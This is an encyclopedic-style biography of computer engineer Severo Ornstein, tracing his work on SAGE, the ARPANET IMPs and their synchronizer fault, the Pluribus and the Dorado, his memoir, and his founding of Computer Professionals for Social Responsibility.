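# Severo Ornstein: from ARPANET and Xerox PARC engineer to founder of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

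## Building the ARPANET's switching computers

Severo Ornstein (born 1930) is an American computer engineer who designed the special hardware for the first ARPANET switching computers. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, from 1969. Ornstein later co-led the building of the Dorado, a fast research computer, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In 1981 he began an email discussion there about nuclear war, which grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an organisation that argued against trusting computers with nuclear warning and missile defence. His engineering work is relevant to that argument because, before he took up the subject in public, he had specified part of an air-defence system that never faced an attack and had helped to find a hardware fault that occurred only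 once in several days.

### From air defence to ARPA's money

Ornstein earned a geology degree at Harvard and was working as a geophysicist for Gulf Research in Pittsburgh when a colleague, Howard Briscoe, taught him to program. They used the manual for Whirlwind, a computer at MIT, and Ornstein's practice programs never ran on any machine. Ornstein (2002) recounts in his memoir, *Computing in the Middle Ages*, that in the summer of 1955 he moved to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where the Air Force was paying for the design of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment.

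SAGE divided the country into sectors and sub-sectors. Each sub-sector had a direction centre, whose computer took in radar data, tracked aircraft and helped operators assign weapons and guide interceptors. When an aircraft crossed a boundary, one centre's computer had to hand it over to the next. The Air Force called this crosstelling, and the laboratory assigned the official specification for it to Ornstein, who by his own account knew nothing about air defence. His telephone lines carried 1,000 bits a second, which he thought ample. In his memoir, he writes that another firm's programmers turned the specification into code; he told Judy O'Neill in *An Interview with Severo Ornstein* (1990) that he had written code as well. He came to believe that SAGE would have failed completely if an enemy had jammed its radars, but he offers no measurements to support this.

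Ornstein later joined the Lincoln group working on the TX-2, an experimental computer. Its designer, Wesley Clark, was considering a machine small enough for a single laboratory, and sent Ornstein round Lincoln to find specialised equipment it might replace. The group developed the machine, called the LINC (Laboratory Instrument Computer), in the early 1960s. Users could take it apart, move it by car and reassemble it elsewhere. The National Institutes of Health paid for about twenty copies, by Ornstein's recollection, and placed them with medical researchers. The LINC group moved from Lincoln to MIT proper and then to Washington University in St. Louis, where Ornstein worked on macromodules, building blocks from which a user could assemble a computer. He disliked St. Louis, and in 1967 he returned to Massachusetts to join Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting firm that had begun in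 acoustics.

ARPA had paid for part of the macromodule work. Its computer office, which J.C.R. Licklider had set up, was by far the largest source of government money for computer research. Ornstein believes that in the mid-1960s hardly anyone outside IBM could do significant work in the field without ARPA's direct or indirect support. This made him uneasy, even though most of the research had no specific military purpose.

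### A small computer at every site

In the middle of 1968 ARPA asked for proposals to build the switching computers of a network. Frank Heart, who headed Ornstein's division at BBN, gave him the document to take home. Ornstein brought it back and said that BBN could certainly build such a thing, but that he could not see why anyone would want it. He told this story at his own expense in 1990 and again in his memoir. He had reason to doubt it. ARPA wanted its research centres to share programs and computers, but their machines differed so much that making them useful to one another looked like an overwhelming amount of work, and it did take years. The request did not mention email, which became the network's most popular use.

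Under ARPA's first plan, the large computers at the research centres, called hosts, would have exchanged messages directly. Each host would have had to work with every kind of machine it was connected to and spend part of its time relaying other hosts' traffic. During a car ride, Clark urged Lawrence Roberts, who was planning the network at ARPA, to put a small auxiliary computer at each site to handle the switching. *IMP*, from the web history Living Internet, places the suggestion at a meeting of ARPA's researchers in Ann Arbor in April 1967. The small computer became the Interface Message Processor, or IMP.

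With an IMP on site, a host had to communicate directly with only one machine, in one standard way. Ornstein and his BBN colleagues also wanted to shield the hosts and the network from each other's problems, as they explained in *The Interface Message Processor for the ARPA Computer Network* (Heart, Kahn and colleagues, 1970). An IMP had to keep working when its host was down, and no host was to be able to change how the network behaved.

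A host passed its IMP a message of up to 8,095 bits, with the destination in the first 32. The IMP cut the message into packets of at most about 1,000 bits, put a header on each, and sent each one separately over the line with the shortest estimated delay. It kept updating those estimates with figures from neighbouring IMPs. Every IMP along the route kept a copy of the packet until the next one acknowledged it, so a packet damaged by line noise normally only had to be sent again. The last IMP reassembled the message, delivered it, and sent back a notice that the next message could be sent. ARPA leased permanent circuits that carried 50,000 bits a second because ordinary telephone switching took seconds to set up a path, far too long for computers exchanging short bursts of data.

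### Ornstein's hardware and Honeywell's

BBN based the IMP on the Honeywell DDP-516, a refrigerator-sized machine with a memory cycle of just under a microsecond, and paid about ten per cent extra for a toughened version. Ornstein designed the hardware that turned it into an IMP, chiefly the interfaces to the host computer and to the modems on the leased lines.

The host interface had to suit computers of different speeds and word lengths. It passed one bit at a time by a handshake in which the receiver signalled that it was ready and the sender signalled that the bit was there, so the exchange ran at the pace of the slower machine. Half of the interface was the same in every IMP, and the rest was specific to the host. On the line side, the hardware marked the beginning and end of each packet and added 24 check bits, which the next IMP recomputed to catch errors. Robert Kahn, an information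 theorist at BBN who later ran ARPA's computer office, worked on the error detection and stayed up with Ornstein until three or four in the morning working on the other parts. Ornstein estimated that his share of the interface design was about 90 per cent complete before BBN won the contract.

The machine also had to run unattended. A program could loop each outgoing line back to its own input, which let BBN test an IMP with no network attached. If the main program failed to reset a "watchdog timer" for about a minute, a program in protected memory took over and requested a complete new copy of the software from a neighbouring IMP.

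Will Crowther, David Walden and Bernie Cosell wrote that software. According to Walden's *The Arpanet IMP Program* (2014), Crowther handled traffic between IMPs, Walden the connection to the hosts, and Cosell the debugging and statistics. Ornstein's recollections are generally reliable on the engineering but need checking on details of staffing and delivery. In the 1990 interview he doubted that Walden had been there at the beginning, until O'Neill corrected him. His memoir places Walden on the software team at the proposal stage, which agrees with Walden's own record. Ornstein also said in the interview that BBN staff rode in the cargo planes with the first IMPs, but he wrote in the memoir that the air transport company refused to allow it.

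Honeywell was supposed to build Ornstein's interfaces into each 516, but its engineer misread the drawings, and the company sent what Ornstein called "cabbages instead of computers". Ornstein and Ben Barker, a recent student from his Harvard course, had to rework the first machine. When Ornstein returned corrected drawings, Honeywell would make three quarters of the corrections and overlook the rest. BBN then insisted on seeing its test programs run at the factory before any machine left. A machine that BBN had refused the day before still arrived at the loading dock, and Ornstein sent the truck back. By Ornstein's own account, Honeywell got it right at about the fourth or fifth machine. BBN still kept to its schedule. The contract had started on 1 January 1969, the first IMP went to the University of California, Los Angeles, around Labor Day, and three more sites had theirs by the end of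 the year.

### The synchronizer failure

Before that first delivery, when the software was running with the lines looped back, the machine began to work perfectly for many hours or days and then halt in a strange state that was never the same twice. BBN had picked the 516 partly because it was a mature product, with hundreds already in service, and nobody else had reported the problem.

Ornstein had encountered the likely cause in St. Louis. A computer of this kind changes state only when its internal clock ticks, and all the changes that one tick triggers must settle before the next. Signals from outside devices are not timed to that clock. If a telephone line signals the arrival of data just as the clock ticks, one part of the machine may register the signal and start to take in the data, while another part misses the signal and continues with the next instruction. Designers guarded against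 this with a synchronizer, a single circuit that samples the outside signal at each tick and records whether it is present, for the rest of the machine to read at the following tick. A signal that just misses one tick is picked up at the next, after only a short delay.

The circuit that stores the answer is a flip-flop, which has two stable states, on and off. The standard design relied on it always reaching one of them well before the next tick. But if the signal changes just as it is sampled, the flip-flop can hang between the two. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a ball that has stopped on top of a hump on a miniature-golf course. The ball will roll down one side or the other, but nobody can predict when. If the flip-flop still hasn't settled at the next tick, different parts of the machine may read the same signal differently, which is the error the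 synchronizer was meant to prevent.

Many engineers did not believe this, and Ornstein recalls serious computer scientists, some of them at MIT, arguing that it could not happen. His former St. Louis colleagues Chaney and Molnar (1973) published oscilloscope pictures in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* that showed commercial flip-flops hovering or oscillating between their two states. They wrote that no fixed waiting time, however long, guarantees that a flip-flop has settled. They also reported that a workshop in April 1972 had revealed significant failure rates in computers from several manufacturers. Ornstein had co-written an earlier warning, "Beware the synchronizer", for a computer conference in September 1972.

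At BBN, Ornstein or Barker, or the two together, thought of the synchronizer; Ornstein could not remember which. It fitted the circumstances, because the IMP's fast interfaces worked the 516's input circuits much harder than most customers' equipment did, and few customers needed the machine to run day and night for months. Barker went through the logic diagrams and found a suspect in the section that handled requests for service from outside devices. The fault came only once in several days, too rarely to watch for on an oscilloscope, so he built a device that triggered that section far more often than the interfaces did. The machine stopped almost at once. With the room lights down, the team could see an occasional faint trace of a failure among the bright traces of correct operation. Honeywell resisted the diagnosis until the 516's original designer came to look at the screen and agreed.

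Barker also devised the repair. Ornstein notes that it could not remove the fault, but it lengthened the expected time between failures from hours to hundreds of years. SemiWiki, a website about the semiconductor industry, instead credits the repair to Ornstein. It describes the repair as halving the synchronizer's clock rate, which gave the flip-flop twice as long to settle, and adds that Honeywell did not accept the change, so each machine had to be modified before it joined the network. Ornstein is the better source on who devised the repair, because he credits Barker rather than himself. His account of Honeywell's response is less reliable. In 1990 he said that the company had to change all its 516s, but in the memoir he says only that he believes it did.

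Why should a little more time make so much difference? Ginosar derives the answer in a few steps. Let the clock tick f_clock times a second and the outside signal change f_data times a second. Around each tick lies a very short window, of length T, in which a change can make the flip-flop hang. Those windows take up a fraction T × f_clock of all time, so the flip-flop hangs T × f_clock × f_data times a second on average. Once it hangs, the tiny voltage difference inside it starts to grow exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.72) in every interval τ, where τ is a constant of the circuit. The smaller the difference at the start, the longer the flip-flop takes to settle, and the starting difference can be as small as you like. That is why no wait is ever certain to be enough. The chance that the flip-flop is still hanging after a time t is exp(−t/τ). Multiply this by the rate of hanging and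 you have the rate of failure; its inverse is the mean time between failures:

MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (T × f_clock × f_data)

Here t is the settling time that the designer allows before the rest of the machine reads the result.

Ginosar's figures for a modern chip under poor conditions illustrate the formula, though they don't describe the 516. The clock ticks a billion times a second, the signal changes 1,000 times a second, T is 200 picoseconds and τ is 100 picoseconds, so the flip-flop hangs 200 times a second. If it has one nanosecond to settle, which is ten times τ, the formula gives exp(10)/200, or about 110 seconds between failures. Two nanoseconds give 28 days, and three give roughly 1,700 years.

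Barker's result is similar. Going from a failure every ten hours to one every 300 years (again, illustrative figures) is an improvement of about 260,000 times, which would require about 12.5 τ of extra settling time. Those intervals are averages for one synchronizer, however, and *Calculating probability of failure*, a University of Washington course note, points out that failure rates add up across a system. The ARPANET had about 60 IMPs by 1975. If each machine failed once every 300 years on average, the network would still have a failure every five years.

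### The Pluribus

By 1972 BBN had installed more than 35 IMPs, and traffic was growing so fast that the network would soon need a more powerful model. *Pluribus* (Katsuki, Elsam and colleagues, 1978) gives the target as ten times the capacity of the 516. Heart had wondered whether BBN could get a powerful computer by combining several small ones, and Ornstein led the resulting design. BBN started from a Lockheed minicomputer, the SUE, and ended up helping Lockheed redesign two of its integrated circuits. Ornstein named the new machine Pluribus, a pun on the motto on the dollar bill and on the machine's multiple buses, the shared sets of wires that connect a computer's parts.

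The Pluribus was a multiprocessor, meaning that several processors worked on one job at the same time. The processors were identical, and any of them could do any task. The programmers divided the IMP's work into short strips of code, and a hardware queue held the numbers of the strips waiting to run. When a processor finished a strip, it took the most urgent number from the queue and ran that strip. Since no processor had a special role, losing one only made the machine somewhat slower.

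Processors, memory and external connections sat on separate buses, each with its own power supply and fans. The circuits that linked the buses were spread among them, so there was no central switch whose failure could stop the whole machine. A machine with full spares had at least one more bus of each type than it needed. If a job required four processors, BBN supplied six, because processors came two to a bus and a whole bus might fail. The extra processors shared the work until they were needed as replacements.

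Most of the protection lay in the software. The processors kept testing one another, and they could cut a faulty part out of the system, or reload a neighbour's program and restart it. They also took in new or repaired modules as soon as someone plugged them in and switched them on. But a faulty processor might itself cut out parts of the system or load its corrupted program into a healthy neighbour, a problem Ornstein compares to those of human society. The designers therefore had the processors vote before removing anything.

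Ornstein states that the goal was for no single failure, short of a total loss of power, to disrupt the machine for more than a brief period. Katsuki and colleagues add that a machine with full spares could also survive many combinations of failures, though not necessarily all, and that not every customer wanted to pay for full spares. BBN accepted occasional lost messages and brief network outages because the hosts would detect the problem and resend. The designers wanted to avoid outages of more than a few minutes. Katsuki and colleagues recommend the approach especially for jobs that can tolerate short interruptions and have some other way to ensure that the final result is correct.

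Ornstein's team liked to invite visitors to try to break the Pluribus by causing one fault at a time. When one man switched off a rack that held several processors, the machine kept running. He then went from rack to rack, flicking each switch on and off as fast as he could. The machine paused but started up again a few seconds later. Walden recalls that it had no simple off switch, so operators stopped it by running a program that shut parts down faster than the machine could restore them.

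In the second half of 1975 ARPA transferred the ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency, which wanted a working utility and had no interest in research. BBN was taking on more military systems, some classified, and Ornstein left for Xerox PARC in early 1976.

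## The Dorado at Xerox PARC and the memoir of 2002

Ornstein did not design the Alto, the personal computer for which PARC is best known. Chuck Thacker and Ed McCreight began building it on 22 November 1972 and had a prototype running by 1 April 1973, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985). *Alto* (Thacker, McCreight and colleagues, 1979) describes the machine as an experiment in personal computing, and Ornstein was not one of the report's five authors. On his first day in PARC's Computer Science Laboratory, in early 1976, someone wheeled an Alto into his office.

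The Alto was about the size of a hotel-room refrigerator. Its user worked with a mouse and a screen, and part of the main memory held one bit for every point on that screen. This took a lot of expensive memory, but it let a program draw any picture and change it quickly. A shared cable, the Ethernet, linked the Altos to one another, to large file stores and to a laser printer.

That first printer filled a room. Gary Starkweather, in another PARC laboratory, fitted a laser into a standard Xerox copier, while Bob Sproull and Butler Lampson moved much of the work of turning a page into dots from special hardware to software. Ornstein's first job at PARC was to design the hardware that was still needed. He had spent his last years at BBN supervising other designers and had no idea how a laser printer worked. Sproull explained it to him in one day at a whiteboard, just before leaving for India.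 The next morning Ornstein found that a workman moving the board had rubbed much of the explanation off with his overalls. Colleagues helped him reconstruct it, and the resulting printer, the Dover, became the main printer at PARC and several other computer science laboratories.

IEEE Spectrum dates the Dovers to 1974, before Ornstein arrived, and credits them to a group under John Ellenby that installed laser heads in used copiers. Ornstein describes his own design work in some detail, so the article may have conflated early copier conversions with the finished printer.

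### Building the Dorado

Pier (1983) recalls in *A Retrospective on the Dorado* that by the mid-1970s PARC's researchers were spending more and more effort getting around the Alto's limited speed and memory, and less trying out new ideas. Lampson and Thacker designed a more powerful successor, the Dorado. Xerox's Systems Development Department, which was meant to turn PARC's ideas into products, was supposed to build the Dorado but decided it needed a smaller, cheaper machine. By the spring of 1977 it was clear that if the Computer Science Laboratory wanted Dorados, it would have to build them itself.

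The laboratory's hardware engineers, including Ornstein, balked. The design, which was the interesting part, was nearly complete, and they wanted to do new work of their own. Bob Taylor, the laboratory's director, called a series of meetings for the whole staff, where Ornstein felt like a condemned man discussing his beheading with his executioners. He thought it over on a long backpacking trip and concluded that the only alternative to agreeing was to leave PARC, as one of the engineers did.

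Taylor's laboratory wanted Ornstein to head the project. He agreed on condition that McCreight lead it with him, since "one of us had to know what he was doing". He also asked for a large crew and scheduled about two years for a working prototype, which everyone else thought absurdly pessimistic. Lampson told him privately that people would never dare to start such projects if they knew how hard they would be. Ornstein thought morale would suffer more if an optimistic schedule began to slip.

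Ornstein writes that the prototype took about the two years he had predicted. Pier, who worked on the machine, gives a chronology that supports this if Ornstein means the second prototype. The team of about ten formed in June 1977, and by the summer of 1978 its first version, Model 0, was running Alto software. The engineers then redesigned nearly every section, and Model 1 worked in the spring of 1979. They had hoped to start production by the middle of 1978 but did not start until 1980, partly because outside suppliers took more than a year to produce the circuit boards reliably. According to Pier, Ornstein and McCreight were co-managers, while Lampson led the team as senior architect.

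### The machine and its instruction fetch unit

The Dorado's processor began a new step every 60 billionths of a second. According to the Computer History Museum's *Dorado Smalltalk screen*, the IBM 360/91, a supercomputer from eleven years earlier, had the same cycle time. The Dorado could hold up to eight megabytes of main memory and had a small, fast cache for data in current use. One processor served both the user's program and the devices, switching among 16 tasks without losing any time. The disk, screen and network had their own tasks, and the user's program ran whenever none of these needed the processor.

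*The Dorado* (Lampson, Pier and colleagues, 1981) contains three technical papers on the machine. Ornstein, Lampson and Gene McDaniel wrote the one on the instruction fetch unit. Pier lists all three as builders of the unit, along with Will Crowther, who had programmed the IMP.

The unit removed a bottleneck. PARC's compilers turned programs into short instructions, most of them one to three bytes long, and the Dorado carried out each one as a series of smaller steps called microinstructions. A simple instruction needed only one or two of these, but fetching it from memory, advancing the program's place-marker and finding the right routine typically took about half a dozen more. Without the unit, the machine would have spent most of its time on this preparation.

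Ornstein and his co-authors assigned this preparation to separate hardware that ran ahead of the processor. It fetched the coming bytes and looked up the first byte of each instruction in a table, which gave the instruction's length and the address of the routine that would carry it out. It then passed these on with any data the routine needed. The hardware worked on six stages at once, as on an assembly line, so under good conditions it had an instruction ready every 60 nanoseconds, or about 16 million times a second. The table could be rewritten and had room for four instruction sets, so the same machine could run programs in several languages.

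Branches are what make this difficult. About one instruction in five tells the computer to continue from somewhere else in the program, often only if some condition holds, and the fetch unit reaches the branch before the processor has worked out the condition. Suppose that an undisturbed assembly line completes one instruction every t seconds, that an instruction takes l seconds to pass through the whole line, and that a fraction w of instructions force the line to empty and start again. The average time per instruction is then

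t + w × l

With five equal stages, l is 5t. If the line stopped at every branch, w would be 0.2 and the average would be 2t, which halves the speed. The Dorado therefore predicted which way each branch would go, using the direction the table gave for that type of branch, and the line emptied only when the prediction was wrong. If one instruction in twenty led to a wrong prediction, the average would fall to 1.25t. Wrong predictions did no damage, because fetching instructions doesn't change the program's data.

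Pier found that the unit doubled the Dorado's speed on such programs, but he also acknowledged its faults. The designers had to fit it on a single board, which left too little room for instructions to queue between stages, and frequent branches still caused long delays. The unit made little difference to Smalltalk, because a typical Smalltalk instruction took thirty to forty microinstructions anyway.

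Lampson and colleagues aimed to run old Alto programs only somewhat faster on the Dorado, since they expected to replace those programs soon. The gain was in new software. According to Pier, a few hours on a Dorado seemed more productive than a whole day on a smaller machine with the same programming system, and in an informal survey expert users put the improvement at two to five times. These are impressions rather than measurements, but the users wrote large programs for a living, and the laboratory went on to order Dorados for all its programming staff.

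The Dorado's speed made faults hard to trace, because so many operations were in progress at once that an error could appear long after its cause had gone. The memory's control circuits also contained a number of obscure design bugs. To find them, the engineers attached an Alto to the Dorado. The Alto calculated the state the Dorado should be in after the next microinstruction, had the Dorado execute that instruction, and reported any difference. In 1983 Pier wrote that the production machines seemed to have no design errors left.

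The team missed two of its goals. It had specified a cycle of 40 nanoseconds, but the complete prototypes ran at 50 and the production machines at 60. The Dorado was also meant to sit in an office, but it was too big, hot and noisy, so PARC put the machines in air-conditioned rooms that had once housed time-sharing computers and ran cables to a screen, keyboard and mouse on each desk. The product department had originally asked for the capacity to handle very fast devices. Lampson believed that with less of that capacity, the Dorado could have been half the size and run programs twice as fast. About 40 were in service by 1983.

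### Mockingbird and retirement

Ornstein says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015) that his father was a well-known pianist and composer and that his mother wrote out his father's music. By 1980, when his work on the Dorado was nearly finished, he wanted to build a machine to do this job, producing a score from what a composer played at a keyboard. He asked Leonard Bernstein, Aaron Copland and other composers whether they composed at the piano. Almost all said that they did, because they were skilled players, but that nobody else did.

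It is easy to record which keys someone strikes and when, but harder to turn the recording into a score, because a score shows the rhythm in symbols and reveals the structure of the music, and the player's timing only hints at these. The more scores Ornstein studied, the more he doubted that a program could work out the rhythm and structure by itself. He had seen too many people fail at this kind of artificial intelligence (AI). Any automatic version would make mistakes that the user had to correct, so he decided to build the correction tools first and automate what he could later. The user would mark the bar lines, chords and note lengths on the recorded notes, and the program would use these marks to make a reasonable guess at the rest, which the user could again correct. John Maxwell, a student from MIT, wrote the program on a Dorado in the summer of 1980 and named it Mockingbird.

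In the summer of 1982, as Ornstein was about to leave for a month's climbing in British Columbia, PARC's personnel office called to say that it had overlooked him in an offer of early retirement. He and his wife, Laura Gould, who also worked at PARC, discussed it on the drive north and put their house up for sale from a roadside phone box. When they returned, the office told him that he had not been eligible after all, but he had already decided to leave, and he negotiated one more year of work followed by early retirement in 1983. He thought that the big questions of computer design were largely settled and that commercial exploitation, which did not interest him, would now take over. He also wanted time for music and for the campaign against nuclear weapons, in which he was already involved. During his last year, Taylor resigned after a clash with PARC's new director, and most of the laboratory's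 senior researchers soon followed him to another company.

### The case for the research machines

The "middle ages" of Ornstein's title run from the early 1950s, when only a few giant computers existed, to the mid-1980s, when computers were spreading through society. His own career, from 1955 to 1983, covers most of that period. He wrote the book because popular histories seemed to him to start in the mid-1970s, with Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and their garages. He argues that research laboratories were by then using personal computers not fundamentally different from those of 2002, and that the entrepreneurs made fortunes from other people's ideas.

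He supports this by working backwards from the Macintosh. Apple took the Macintosh's way of working from the Alto, after Jobs had visited PARC and hired Larry Tesler, one of the Alto's main programmers. PARC had refined methods that Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, demonstrated in public in 1968. Engelbart's demonstration was preceded by the LINC of 1962, which Ornstein regards as the first computer designed specifically for individual use, and the LINC by the TX-2 and Whirlwind.

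Some of these links have good support elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum counts the Macintosh among the products that grew out of PARC's work. It also traces the Alto's method of sharing one processor among many tasks to the TX-2, and so does Pier. The evidence for a link from the LINC to the Alto is weaker. Ornstein shows that both machines gave one person a screen and full control, but he names nothing that the Alto's designers took from the LINC. The history he prefers also links his own workplaces, since he worked on the LINC before joining PARC.

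Ornstein concedes the strongest objection to his argument, which is that if a "personal" computer is one that most people can own, price and availability matter, and cheap microprocessor chips made the difference. The LINC was meant to cost about $25,000. His argument holds for the design of the personal computer but is much weaker on how it reached the public.

### Doubts about speech, AI and networks

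One chapter of the memoir covers promises about computing that were not fulfilled. Ornstein's main example is speech. Around 1960 some enthusiasts predicted that people would soon be dictating freely to machines, because understanding speech seemed easy. He explains that it was hard because people do it without knowing how, and so cannot tell a computer how. Speakers also leave no clear gaps between words, so a listener probably has to understand some of the meaning to find where one word ends and the next begins. He tells a similar story about translation, and calls the hype around AI in the 1980s typical. Many of the enthusiasts had taken public money for their work, and he complains that nobody publicly withdrew the predictions.

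In 2002 Ornstein wrote that computers still could not understand the continuous speech that any young child follows. That is no longer true, and machine translation has also become routine. He had expected steady improvement and allowed that engineers might succeed without understanding how people do it. He complained about experts who promised results long before they had grounds to, which he thought damaged the credibility of the whole field.

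He was just as cautious about networks, including the one he had helped to build. He wrote that the verdict on their benefits and drawbacks was "by no means in", and he could imagine outcomes far more ominous than those advertised at the time. He compared networks with television, which its promoters had hailed as a great educator and which, in his opinion, had mostly lowered the level of public life and corrupted politics. He thought networks might do better because they let people answer back. After retiring, he disconnected from the network for nearly ten years, until his son arrived with a modem.

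### The fire-lookout's map

At the start of the book, Ornstein warns readers about its limits. A college roommate spent the summer of 1950 in a fire lookout in the mountains of Washington State and drew a map of what he could see. Compared with official maps, his enlarged the country near the lookout and crowded everything distant around the edges. Ornstein expected his own history to be distorted in the same way. He considered working through archives, but that looked like a lot of work.

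He relied on memory instead. Wesley Clark and another former colleague, Les Earnest, read the manuscript and pointed out his worst mistakes. Otherwise he used his friends' recollections only where they supported his own "sometimes hazy memories", so they are a poor check on him. The book agrees well with what Pier wrote about the Dorado two decades earlier. But Ornstein devotes only three paragraphs to CPSR and the missile-defence dispute, although he and Gould spent years building and running the organisation. In one of those paragraphs he calls Alexander Haig, Reagan's Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense.

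## Why Ornstein turned to nuclear war and founded CPSR

In his memoir, Ornstein traces his doubts about military work to the 1950s. Over almost twenty years he turned down some of this work, did some despite his doubts, and was uneasy about relying on ARPA's money. He had grown up in a family of liberal Democrats and attended Quaker schools near Philadelphia, though in an interview with the Computer History Museum he praised the schools only for the education they gave him.

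### Doubts about military work, 1957–1976

In 1957 MIT concluded that air defence was becoming a permanent business and that the university should get out of it. It decided to move that part of Lincoln Laboratory into a new company, the MITRE Corporation, and expected Ornstein's group to go along. His boss, Charles Zraket, a future president of MITRE, urged him to come and said they would ride in the general's car. That was just what Ornstein didn't want, and he and one other man stayed behind.

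Ornstein later gave three reasons for this decision. In 1990 he told O'Neill that he preferred research to building an air-defence system. In his memoir he added a political reason: he remembered the country before the Second World War, and disliked the large standing military and constant fear of the Soviets that had come since. In 2015 he said he had not wanted to become a civilian employee of the Air Force. He gave all three explanations after CPSR's founding, and the earliest included no political motive, so he may have given politics more weight in hindsight.

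Despite his doubts, Ornstein next joined Frank Heart's group at Lincoln, where he and Will Crowther worked on a missile-tracking radar. The group wanted to know whether a radar that missed a missile re-entering the atmosphere could still detect the missile's wake. Ornstein writes that he was starting to dislike military work but thought the question important, so he put his concerns aside. At Wallops Island in Virginia, the experimenters launched multi-stage rockets, turned the last stage around above the atmosphere and fired it back down. A computer stored the radar antenna's path as it tracked the rocket, so that the antenna could retrace the path and look for a wake.

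Near the ground the radar could not pick out the rocket among echoes from the landscape, so an operator had to follow the launch through a telescope fixed to bicycle handlebars, which steered the antenna. He expected the slow take-off seen on television, but the solid-fuel rocket left so fast that his head whipped back while his hands never moved. At the second launch a colleague's camera flash blinded him. Ornstein does not recall whether the radar ever found a wake. He tells the story to show that engineers can rarely define such a system fully in advance, because some of its problems appear only in use. CPSR later made a similar point about missile defence.

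While BBN was building the ARPANET, Ornstein wore a "resist" button against the Vietnam War, which he had considered a terrible mistake from the start. His Harvard students noticed it. When he met some of them outside a meeting where the faculty was considering a stand against the war, they hurried him in. On the way to a meeting at the Pentagon, he told Heart that he might pin the button on the general's jacket when they all hung up their coats. Neither man was sure whether Ornstein would do it.

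Ornstein gave three reasons why he could consistently object to military computing while the Defense Department was paying him: ARPA's research was general, its money was hard to avoid, and the network seemed "benign enough". All three are open to challenge. He acknowledges that the department hoped for military uses, and he also writes that nobody can set limits on the uses of a general-purpose computer. If so, the generality of the research did not keep it out of weapons. The ARPANET itself passed to a military communications agency in 1975. ARPA was also not the only source of money, since the National Institutes of Health had paid for the LINC.

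But Ornstein could take the money without approving of how the government distributed it. He thought ARPA's computer office was one of the most productive things the Defense Department funded. He objected to research having to go through the military, because this distorted national priorities and left too little for other needs. He told O'Neill that a reformed National Science Foundation should have paid for it instead. Someone can hold that view and still accept the salary, provided he says so openly and refuses to work on weapons. Ornstein came close to meeting both conditions, though the missile radar was the clearest exception and the money still made him uncomfortable.

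By the mid-1970s Ornstein's work was changing. He, Laura Gould and a BBN colleague went to Chile, then under Augusto Pinochet's military government, to lecture on networks to senior people in banking and communications. They kept asking who their hosts were and got evasive replies. The host turned out to be a military man in dark glasses, trained at the US Air Force Academy, who told them over dinner that Chileans barely understood what they needed. Ornstein went back to his hotel feeling he needed a bath.

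At BBN he now wanted nothing to do with the incoming classified work. He had offers from PARC and from a small Burroughs research group in La Jolla, but could not choose between them and told an astonished Heart that he would stay. A year later he again objected to the classified work, and left for PARC. PARC had a reputation as a place to do computer research without pressure to seek ARPA's money, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of CPSR based on its archives and interviews with seven of its leading figures.

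### The message of October 1981

Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, and Ornstein writes that he soon began to fear for his own life. He had worried about nuclear stockpiles for years, but mainly as a threat to future generations. Now it seemed to him that neither Reagan nor the Soviet leaders grasped what the weapons would do, and he thought either side might blunder into war. As he put it to O'Neill, they were going to kill him, his children and his grandchildren without having any idea what they were doing.

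In October 1981 Ornstein emailed the staff at PARC in response to what he considered increasingly irresponsible statements by Secretary of State Haig, though he does not specify them. According to the memoir, he set out his concerns and announced a new discussion group. As he recalled it for the Computer History Museum, he mostly said he was worried about nuclear war and asked what the others thought.

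Sending it took some nerve, because his colleagues never discussed politics at work. Replies came almost immediately. Some people agreed with him, while others told him he had no business raising such things at work, or that the country had to be strong. Those who agreed started talking among themselves.

Finn and DuPont give him a slightly smaller role, writing that he joined other PARC researchers to form a mailing list. Their version is not independent of his, because they cite an interview with Ornstein and Gould, which IT History Society's *Severo M. Ornstein* dates to 17 November 1994. The accounts are compatible if his message came first and the others then set up the list with him.

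Ornstein does not mention computer errors in any of his accounts of the message, although other people were already writing about them. *‘Launch On Warning’* (Schaefer, 1981), in the November–December issue of the magazine *Science for the People*, described the shock at several recent errors that had come dangerously close to setting off a nuclear war. Schaefer was active in High Technology Professionals for Peace, a Boston group that tried to find people jobs outside defence contracting.

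Ornstein did not at first want to start another organisation because he expected overhead and wasted effort. He told O'Neill that others eventually persuaded him that computing was tied closely enough to the arms race to make an organisation worthwhile. He also came to think that the public saw computer people as wizards of a sort, like doctors or priests, and might listen to them on nuclear war when it would not listen to a shoe salesman.

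### From mailing list to organisation

The group at PARC was soon meeting regularly, joined by Stanford researchers and students, other people from the industry and local activists. PARC's managers did not support the activity, but they made no threats. Finn and DuPont contrast this with Silicon Valley's chip factories, where employers fired union organisers. They think it helped that CPSR's members presented their activity as a moral choice rather than labour action. Even so, a major computing conference refused the group a booth, and some members lost professional opportunities because military funding was so common in their field.

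At a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982, the group settled on the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Its main model was Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' organisation dating from the 1960s whose members used their professional standing to oppose nuclear war. Other professions were also organising against nuclear war. Sperry (2018), in *Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility*, dates a similar group of architects and designers to 1981.

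Writers give different years for CPSR's founding because they date different events. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* dates the discussion group to October 1981 and its creation of CPSR to 1982, which agrees with the memoir. Finn and DuPont place CPSR's registration as a non-profit organisation in early 1983, and Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* also dates its incorporation to 1983. In *Nurturing the Cybercommons*, Schuler (2001) announced CPSR's twentieth anniversary for 2001, so CPSR itself counted from the discussion group's start in 1981.

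One biography of Ornstein dates CPSR's founding to 1980, which is too early. Reagan was elected that year, and Ornstein loosely dated his own alarm to 1980 and 1981. Schuler (2013) mistook CPSR's original purpose, writing in *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* that it began in 1981 to question the computerisation of war through the Strategic Computing Initiative. That military research programme did not exist until 1983.

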